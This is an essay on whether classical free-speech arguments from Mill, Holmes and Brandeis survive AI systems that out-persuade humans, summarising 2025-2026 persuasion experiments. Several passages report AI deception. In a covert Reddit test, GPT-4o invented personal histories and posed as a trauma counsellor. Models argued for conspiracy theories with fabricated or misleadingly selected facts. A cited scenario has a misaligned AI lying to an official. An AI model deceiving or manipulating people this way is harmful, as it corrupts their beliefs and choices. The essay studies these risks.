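# Free speech and open debate when AI systems surpass human abilities

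## What the case for free speech assumes about the people arguing

Freedom of speech is the liberty to state and publish opinions without punishment by the state or, on broader accounts, by one's neighbours. Classical liberalism is the tradition that limits government by individual rights, above all speech, conscience, property and equality before the law. Some liberals have defended free speech as a natural right, and others because they distrust any official with the power to censor. The most widely read defence is based on the consequences of open debate, in which anyone may state or answer any view and listeners judge for themselves. Such debate helps people find and correct their mistakes, and people who can do that can govern themselves.

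The original defence of free speech rests on a claim about how humans argue. The writers who made it knew only human speakers and listeners, so they had no reason to ask what would happen if something that argued better than any person joined in. In *Liberalism in the Age of AI*, the philosopher Alexander Kanev (2025) asked whether classical liberalism depends on features of human cognition that AI may change, though he also thought AI could strengthen liberal democracy by making citizens collectively wiser. In *Mill versus the Algorithm*, the writer Claire Berlinski (2026) announced a symposium for that September on whether the internet, social media and AI should change the value people place on free speech. Answering these questions has to start with what the original defence takes for granted.

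### Mill's argument

The fullest version comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was a utilitarian who judged rules by their effects on human well-being, and he expressly gave up any appeal to abstract rights. So he had to show that silencing even an opinion almost everybody rejects does damage. He thought the damage fell mainly on people who never get to hear the opinion, including those not yet born, and he worked through three cases.

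A silenced opinion may be true. The people suppressing it will deny this, but they can be wrong, and by refusing it a hearing they treat their own certainty as settling the matter for everyone. Mill called this an assumption of infallibility. He considered the objection that governments already act on fallible judgment when they levy taxes and fight wars, so they may also suppress a doctrine they sincerely believe to be dangerous. His reply, on which most of the chapter depends, is that a government has some reason to rely on a belief if everyone has been free to attack it and it has survived. A government that forbids the attack loses that reason. He wrote that "a being with human faculties" cannot have any rational assurance of being right on any other terms.

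Mill's hardest example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the wisest and gentlest of rulers. Marcus Aurelius authorised the persecution of Christians because he believed, after honest reflection, that the new religion would dissolve the society he was responsible for. Mill argued that anyone who proposes to punish an opinion today should first be confident of being wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

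Mill thought the most common case is that the silenced opinion is partly true. Popular opinions on morals and politics usually contain part of the truth, exaggerated and cut off from the rest, and dissenters often hold a missing part. In Mill's view, the eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation were on the whole nearer the truth than Rousseau, but Rousseau still saw the worth of a simple life and how much hypocrisy polite society breeds, which they had lost sight of. Very few people can weigh such half-truths fairly on their own, so it happens through a rough fight between partisans. Mill said each side needs advocates of "equal talent and energy", because otherwise the better-defended side prevails whatever the merits.

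Suppression does harm even when the silenced opinion is plainly false and the received one is the whole truth, because people who never hear a belief attacked come to hold it as a "dead dogma". They forget the reasons for it and eventually lose track of what it means. Mill's example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely professed that the poor are blessed but looked to their neighbours to decide how far to act on it. To prevent this, people have to hear the opposing case from those who believe it and will defend it as well as they can, not just from a teacher's summary.

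Mill argued that censorship is not justified even if ordinary people trust experts to answer objections for them. The experts must still meet the objections in their strongest form, and nobody can know that their answers are satisfactory unless the objectors are free to dispute them.

Mill defended free speech despite doubting most people's judgment. On any matter that is not self-evident, he wrote, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge it, and the hundredth is only comparatively better. He relied on people's ability to correct their errors through experience and through the discussion needed to interpret it. He also doubted that truth naturally wins. He listed the Lollards, the Hussites and other movements that persecution had crushed, and called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of many "pleasant falsehoods". He thought truth's only real advantage was that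 people would rediscover it, perhaps several times over centuries, until it reappeared in a period when it escaped persecution. He expected debate to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who listens to both sides, rather than the partisans, whom free discussion often makes worse.

This mechanism is slow and tolerates a great deal of bad judgment, but it needs onlookers who hear more than one side and can eventually change their minds. In *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, the legal scholar Vincent Blasi (2024) calls this ability to change one's mind corrigibility and treats it as the key to Mill's whole argument. He also points out that Mill gave absolute protection only to a narrow category, "thought and discussion", which means roughly the attempt to influence opinion on matters of general interest by saying things that can be true or false. For example, a man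 may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but he may not shout it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

Mill gave little weight to the harm that protected speech might do. Blasi attributes this to Mill's belief that the overall benefits of free discussion were so large that he didn't need to weigh harms case by case. If he is right, Mill's argument rests on an empirical assumption that could become false if the conditions of debate changed. Blasi considered whether digital technology had made it false. Speakers can now "refute" a view by burying it in noise, bots can mislead people about what the public thinks, and audiences can filter out whatever might unsettle them. He concluded that the argument still holds, because new voices can reach large audiences more easily than before and because the ideal of an open mind matters most when it is hardest to maintain.

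For flooding, though, the only remedy Blasi could find that Mill would accept was the character of the audience, its willingness to resist being swayed by sheer volume. That is a lot to expect of listeners. Blasi treats AI as one more tool for capturing attention, and his conclusion does not obviously extend to a system that can out-argue the person it is talking to.

### Holmes's market and Brandeis's remedy

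Two American judges gave the argument its best-known legal forms and changed it in the process. The National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)* recounts the first case, in which a group of Russian immigrants circulated leaflets against sending American troops to revolutionary Russia. They received twenty-year sentences under the Sedition Act of 1918, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that people who have seen many fiercely held beliefs overturned over time may come to see that they do better by "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in "the competition of the market". Later writers shortened this to the marketplace of ideas, the claim that true or better ideas tend to win acceptance when all may compete.

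Holmes asked more of listeners than Mill had, because he made their acceptance the test of truth. Mill distinguished truth from acceptance, so he could admit that whole centuries had accepted nonsense. If a speaker became able to win acceptance for almost anything, Mill's bystanders would struggle but might recover over time, while Holmes's test would no longer measure truth. Holmes did call his theory an experiment, and he allowed for stopping speech that threatened immediate and serious harm.

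His dissent also rested on the speakers' weakness, which made them safe to tolerate. Nobody could suppose, he wrote, that a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed an immediate danger to the American war effort. Much of the traditional comfort with free speech probably rests on similar reasoning, which doesn't apply to a speaker that can hold a separate conversation with every citizen at once.

Justice Louis Brandeis, who had joined that dissent, wrote his own opinion eight years later. California had convicted Anita Whitney under a law against "criminal syndicalism" after she attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis voted with the majority to let the conviction stand, because Whitney had not argued at trial that her conduct posed no clear and present danger, and because other testimony pointed to a conspiracy. His reasoning nevertheless favoured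 protecting speech. The opinion, which the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)* excerpts at length, describes public discussion as a political duty and an inert people as the greatest menace to freedom. Brandeis wanted citizens to be able to do their part in governing, and the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case* contrasts his view with Holmes's more abstract argument that ideas should have their chance in the market.

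From this Brandeis drew the remedy of "more speech, not enforced silence". Courts have invoked it ever since as the counterspeech doctrine, according to the Freedom Forum's *'More Speech, Not Enforced Silence'*. People tend to drop the start of his sentence, "If there be time", by which he meant time to expose a falsehood through discussion and avert the harm through education. He accepted that the state might suppress speech if serious harm would come before there was time for discussion. The Supreme Court adopted much of this in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, and since then American governments have generally been able to restrict advocacy only if the speaker is aiming at immediate lawless action and is likely to produce it.

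All three men relied on time. Mill expected people to rediscover suppressed truths in the course of ages, Holmes wanted to leave the correction of evil counsels to time, and Brandeis made time an explicit condition. None of them said how much time a correction takes, presumably because people made both the errors and the corrections, at about the same speed.

### Where Mill drew the line

Directly after stating that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, Mill added that this doctrine applies only to human beings "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children because they still need care and protection from their own actions. Notoriously, he also excluded "backward states of society", whose people he considered collectively under age. He held that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded.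 In his view, liberty has no application until people can improve through "free and equal discussion", and until then they can only obey a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne, if they are fortunate enough to have one.

Mill spent thirty-five years working for the East India Company, through which Britain ruled much of India. The exclusion clearly suited his employer, since it let the rulers define maturity and decide when their subjects had reached it. But a modern reader can't delete the passage and keep the rest of the argument, because Mill defended free discussion by its results and so needed some account of who gets those results. His defence was conditional from the beginning, and it looked unconditional only because he believed that every nation his readers needed to consider had met the condition long ago.

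AI reopens the question. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Present systems fall short of that, by more in some areas than in others. Progress in mathematics has been fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models have done less well at open-ended invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that two models could not devise a training method as good as a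 recent human one.

If the gap opens anyway and people become to AI systems roughly what children are to adults, does the exclusion cover everyone?

One can argue that Mill's exception for children could also cover adults. He left children out because they need protection from their own actions, and that reason doesn't depend on age. If an adult's choices looked as ill-informed to an AI system as a six-year-old's look to a parent, the same reason would seem to apply to the adult.

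Mill is better read, though, as setting a threshold, the ability to improve through discussion, rather than ranking people by how well they judge. People do not lose that ability when something more intelligent appears. Mill already believed that nearly everyone judged badly compared with a few, and he still wanted nearly everyone to be free. He used Marcus Aurelius to show why even a ruler far wiser than his subjects should not be trusted to decide which opinions people may express.

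But the threshold reading leaves unclear what "equal" means in "free and equal discussion". It may mean only that nobody gets to silence anybody else, in which case people could have such a discussion with a superintelligence. It may also mean that the parties can follow each other's arguments. Mill's remark about equal talent and energy suggests that he thought ability affected the outcome, whatever he thought about rights. His argument against infallibility, too, is about beings with human faculties. And he said that diversity of opinion would stay useful until mankind reached a stage of intellectual advancement that then seemed "at an incalculable distance". He did not consider that some other party might reach that stage when mankind had not.

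A further difficulty, perhaps the most serious, is that whether adults count as mature in Mill's sense depends partly on who else is talking. His mature people are those whom others can guide to their own improvement "by conviction or persuasion". If AI systems could persuade a population of nearly anything, persuasion would guide those people, but it is far from clear that it would improve them. They might be as intelligent as Mill's readers were and still fail his test because the discussion around them had changed.

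Even then, it would not follow that AI systems should rule. Adults keep certain decisions from children, such as votes and contracts, and shield them from certain speakers, such as advertisers. Applied to people and AI systems, the first practice would take authority away from people, while the second would restrict the AI systems and leave human speech alone. Someone could accept that people are like children when facing a very persuasive AI system and still want only the second. Mill's proviso that a despot must bring about improvement also fits badly with permanent guardianship. If AI systems stayed far ahead indefinitely, people might never be able to check whether any improvement had taken place, and would have to take their guardians' word for it, as the Company's subjects did.

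### The argument in steps

Put together, these texts suggest an argument that runs well beyond anything their authors intended. Open debate works, in the sense that it corrects errors and keeps people self-governing, only if certain conditions hold:

1. **Merit moves listeners.** Better evidence and arguments have some advantage in winning belief. Holmes needed this to be fairly strong, whereas Mill needed only that wrong opinions gradually yield.
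2. **People can answer falsehood.** Somebody has the ability to reply, and the reply arrives before the harm does, which is Brandeis's condition.
3. **Voices stand for persons.** When a thousand people seem to hold a view, about a thousand people hold it. Neither Mill nor the judges stated this, and in a world of pamphlets they hardly needed to.
4. **People's judgment deserves authority.** Listeners are mature in Mill's sense, so that what they conclude ought to count.
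5. **Society can find and reverse its mistakes.** Mill called this the source of everything respectable in human beings, and Karl Popper and Friedrich Hayek later built defences of democracy and of markets on related ideas.
6. **Citizens can defend their rights.** Persecution has always succeeded, Mill observed, except where the heretics were too strong a party to crush.
7. AI systems that outperform people across domains undermine these conditions.
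8. So the present institutions of free speech and self-government are insufficient.

If each of the first six conditions is necessary, losing any one of them is enough to reach the conclusion. This makes the argument powerful, but a critic can object that debate never needed a condition in the strong form that AI threatens. Mill's low expectations of the average listener support this objection. Step 7 also combines developments that could happen separately. A very persuasive AI system threatens the first condition even if only one copy exists, while a million copies of a mediocre system might ruin the third without affecting the first. The conclusion is also modest, since an institution can be insufficient and still be worth repairing.

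Tony Rost (2026) makes a closely related argument in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost claims that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly equal cognitive abilities, and that under a superintelligent authority some of the theories' requirements fail in ways no institutional design can fix. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that the standard arguments for markets and democracy largely still hold with advanced AI, even if the institutions need updating, "perhaps radically".

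## How much more persuasive AI systems are than people, and why

Mill wanted opposing sides to have advocates of equal talent and energy. People and AI systems are no longer equal in this way in at least one setting, typed conversation between strangers. The best measurement comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data. People and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations.

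### The contest

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. Software chose the persuader at random, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the researchers counted only the change in opinion beyond the change in that group. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had instructions to argue by providing information.

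The researchers tried hard to find people who might be more persuasive than the AI. They began with ordinary members of an online survey panel, then held a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 panel members and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on which proposals to argue for. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. Everyone but the ordinary panel members competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI.

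| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary panel members | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth; no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 a conversation; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
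| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 a conversation; 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, prizes, about £10 a conversation; 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their one-point improvement could easily be chance. The table may understate the benefit of coaching, because the 4.6-point lead uses AI results averaged over three experiments. Before coaching, the debaters had trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

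Even the best individual human persuaders seem to have been less persuasive than the AI. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average in those experiments. The AI led on all ten proposals. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

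These effects are large for 15 minutes of typing, but the AI was far from irresistible. More than half of its opponents were not persuaded, and an elite debater had nearly two-thirds of the AI's effect.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

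### Why the AI won

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added to the second experiment an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error under two points either way. The full-speed AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed version.

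This is the strongest evidence about causes, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow AI. They restricted speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But it shows that the AI's lead came from producing more text than a person can in the same time. At a human pace, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion debater.

The researchers attribute the greater persuasiveness of longer replies to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a speaker makes in a conversation. Longer replies contain more claims, and people who hear more claims change their minds more. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Once the researchers adjusted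 for the number of claims, it made little difference whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Participants' own ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

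*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had already suggested this explanation. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion 27% further than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political psychologists favour did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared, added less than half a point on average.

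Claim density probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The evidence for it is mostly a correlation across group averages, and one comparison in the 2026 experiments fits it poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they still made fewer than five. Yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Either the debaters had some other strength or each of the AI's claims was less persuasive than theirs.

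Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why extra claims persuade. Each one might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments, true and false alike, as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for open debate. If listeners are finding the argument that answers their own doubts, debate is working much as Mill hoped. If they are responding to the number of arguments, this is the flooding for which Blasi found no remedy except the audience's character.

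The rules of the contest also favoured the AI somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might narrow the AI's lead.

### Fading effects and scarce attention

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people answered, a median of ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

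Much of the fading may happen early. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The remaining two points are more worrying if the effects of repeated conversations add up. An AI that people talk to every day could move them a long way if each new conversation left another two points behind, but not if later conversations only restored what had faded. Nobody has yet tested which of these happens.

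A moderate average effect may also combine many people who are hard to persuade with some who are easy. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a claim after every message from GPT-5, which was arguing against their initial view. About half barely changed their views. The rest changed a lot early on, then drifted partway back before the conversation ended. This evidence is only suggestive, because this part of the analysis covered just 84 people.

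All these participants were paid, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 experiments. Outside a survey, someone who dislikes an argument can close the window. The social scientist Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful but not revolutionary. Ben Tappin, who worked on the Hackenburg experiments, similarly argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how much it persuades each of them.

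The researcher Linch accepts the laboratory results but doubts that they carry over to the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026), Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, shaping what a whole public takes for granted, and deception. Linch's best guess is that AI systems are between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in this sense, mainly because AI persuasion has had much less visible effect on the world than one would expect from professional-level skill. Linch admits that this is an overall impression rather than a measurement. Covert persuasion would also be hard to see.

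Attention may also be less scarce than it seems. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics. These chatbots are mostly not used to persuade them of anything, but a company that wanted to use its chatbot that way would already have an audience.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do, as opposed to what they tell a survey. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on the petition's website and agreed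 to receive updates from the organisation behind it.

Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with talking to an AI about something unrelated. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so these figures measure AI's effect but not its advantage over people. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and these participants, too, were paid for their time.

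More surprisingly, effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

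The experiments could have missed a modest relationship, because they compared so few versions and all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. But the researchers also found a plausible reason for the split. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Facts can persuade doubters, but supporters already agree and mainly need prompting to sign. One such prompt, getting people to plan when and where they would sign, raised signatures by 21.2 points among supporters and doubters combined.

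So claim density explains how AI changes opinions, but probably not how it gets people to act. There is no good explanation for why the AI raised much more money than the canvassers, because the researchers did not test a slowed-down AI in that experiment. A political campaign could therefore gain a lot from AI without changing anyone's mind, by mobilising people who already agree with it.

### Is there a ceiling?

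One argument for extrapolating from these results to superintelligent AI is that persuasiveness has risen with computing power and training. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computation to train a model made it move opinion by a further 1.6 points. Post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training, could add more, and two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

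There is also a theoretical argument, based on *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024), which models persuasion as a search for the right message. The paper proves that finding one is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method does it quickly in every case, but that adopting the message is easy once someone else supplies it. A more capable searcher might therefore find persuasive messages that human advocates have missed, even when all the facts are public. The proof does not show how many such messages exist, and the search is NP-hard for AI systems too.

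Laboratory tests may also understate what existing models can do, partly because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. When researchers in Zurich covertly had it post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th. There it invented personal histories and, from one account, posed as a trauma counsellor.

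The argument for a limit on AI's persuasiveness is that listeners can resist it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes, is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists super-persuasion among the dangers of advanced AI, but also notes that people often refuse to change their ethical or political beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument.

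*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most definite prediction of a ceiling on persuasion. They think trained people are already close to that ceiling because so much of the outcome is unpredictable, so they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The experiments since then do not refute this, because people lose nothing by saying in a survey that they have changed their mind about a policy, and they often give small sums to charity of their own accord. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made that objection to an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus.

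Even if AI systems could never persuade people to ruin themselves, that limit would do little to protect open debate. Most political opinions have almost no practical consequences for the people who hold them, and a single vote hardly ever changes the voter's own circumstances, so an AI might still be able to change someone's view on an issue like immigration.

Earlier estimates of how persuasive AI can become have depended on the format. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024) put the limit for single written messages at about 12 points, but said that models trained to persuade might do better. A year later, the estimate for the most persuasive AI in conversation was already higher. Voice, video and months of acquaintance could raise it again, or they could help human persuaders more than AI.

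The lead that researchers have measured so far is weak evidence for superhuman persuasion, because it came from the volume of text, which can't increase much further. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,750 words, which would take most people around seven minutes to read, half the length of a typical conversation. An AI that already answers in under a second can't gain much by being faster. Further gains would have to come from better arguments, the listener's trust or lies, and the experiments provide little evidence of how much any of these could add.

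Some of the people most worried about AI persuasion do not expect it to be limitless, and the scenarios they describe do not require it to be. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* concedes that an AI may never convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Its example is a more believable lie, in which a government official's AI tells her, with evidence, that a trusted adviser is secretly working against her. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage in persuasion could be enough for a company whose chatbots already reach almost a billion people.

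## Whether true claims still have an advantage

Persuasive speakers are compatible with open debate, and Mill wanted them, provided both sides had them. His argument, and Holmes's even more so, depends on a truth advantage, meaning that a speaker is more persuasive when arguing for something true than for something false.

Suppose a conversation with an AI system moves a listener 13 points towards whatever it argues for, true or false. A listener who hears both sides equally often ends up where she began, but if one side can pay for twice as many conversations, opinion moves its way whether or not it is right. Now suppose true arguments move her 15 points and false ones 11. Hearing each side once then moves her four points closer to the truth, and doubling the skill of both sides would double that movement. Real opinions don't add up this neatly, but the example shows why more persuasive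 speakers could make a debate either better or worse.

If true claims have no advantage over false ones, a better persuader can move people further toward either. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people's answers to a quiz. Both raised accuracy when they argued for right answers and lowered it when they argued for wrong ones, but Claude's effect was larger in each case. Humans arguing for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, to 62.4%.

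### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true, and discussed it for several minutes with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. Automated fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so an AI arguing for a theory was usually arguing for a false claim.

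The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, and the gap between those two effects could easily be chance. Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and increased their trust in AI more after talking to it. Some of this may be because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. Removing the safeguards made little difference. In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and about as well.

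Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI convinced many people that the theory might be partly true, while the debunking AI got a smaller group to largely abandon it. If the changes that matter are mostly large, this is a real advantage for truth. But belief started slightly above the midpoint, so more people probably had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by that much, which may explain part of the gap.

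Correction also undid the false persuasion. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also got a correction, but they kept their new opinion.

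This is Brandeis's remedy under close to ideal conditions, though. The reply came within minutes, from a system that had read everything the listener had been reading, and after an admission that the listener might have been deceived. Outside a laboratory, nobody makes that admission, and the conversation is usually private. The correcting AI was also told to attack false claims, while a rival trying to mislead people would attack true ones.

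In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points, but its arguments for them dropped to 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments. In about 15% of conversations the AI refused to make the case for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. But when it did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of what it had been when it was allowed to lie. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

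The remaining 4.6 points are worrying because only 6% of the AI's supporting claims were false, down from 23%. It could still mislead by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little to object to.

In the fourth experiment, four newer models with their normal safeguards responded very differently to the same instruction to argue for the theory.

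| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

When the researchers told the models to argue against the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was therefore somewhat better at promoting conspiracy theories than at debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking. Making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive, since Claude raised belief the most and made the fewest false claims of the three models that followed instructions. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions.

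Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. True claims had a clear advantage on this measure. After people heard the case against their theory, the proportion who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish an opposing one rose by 22. After Claude, Grok or Gemini made the case for the theory, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from zero.

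Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, public debate might stay healthier than private opinion. However, the posts in their study were hypothetical, and people who vote in secret don't risk their reputation.

### Whether listeners can tell

Scholars doubted that competition favours truth long before AI could argue. *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (Goldman and Cox, 1996) disputes the thesis that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech, arguing that the thesis is wrong about what competitive markets maximise. Such markets are good at supplying what people will pay for, and people also pay for comfort, entertainment and confirmation of what they already think.

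Another problem is that buyers of information may never learn that what they bought was false, whereas someone who buys a leaky umbrella finds out when it rains. Goldman and Cox connected this to the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Careful reporting could lose out to fabrication in the same way, since it costs more to produce and may look no different to the reader. Gentzkow and Shapiro, economists who studied competition among newspapers, cite similar doubts from legal scholars in the 1970s and 1980s.

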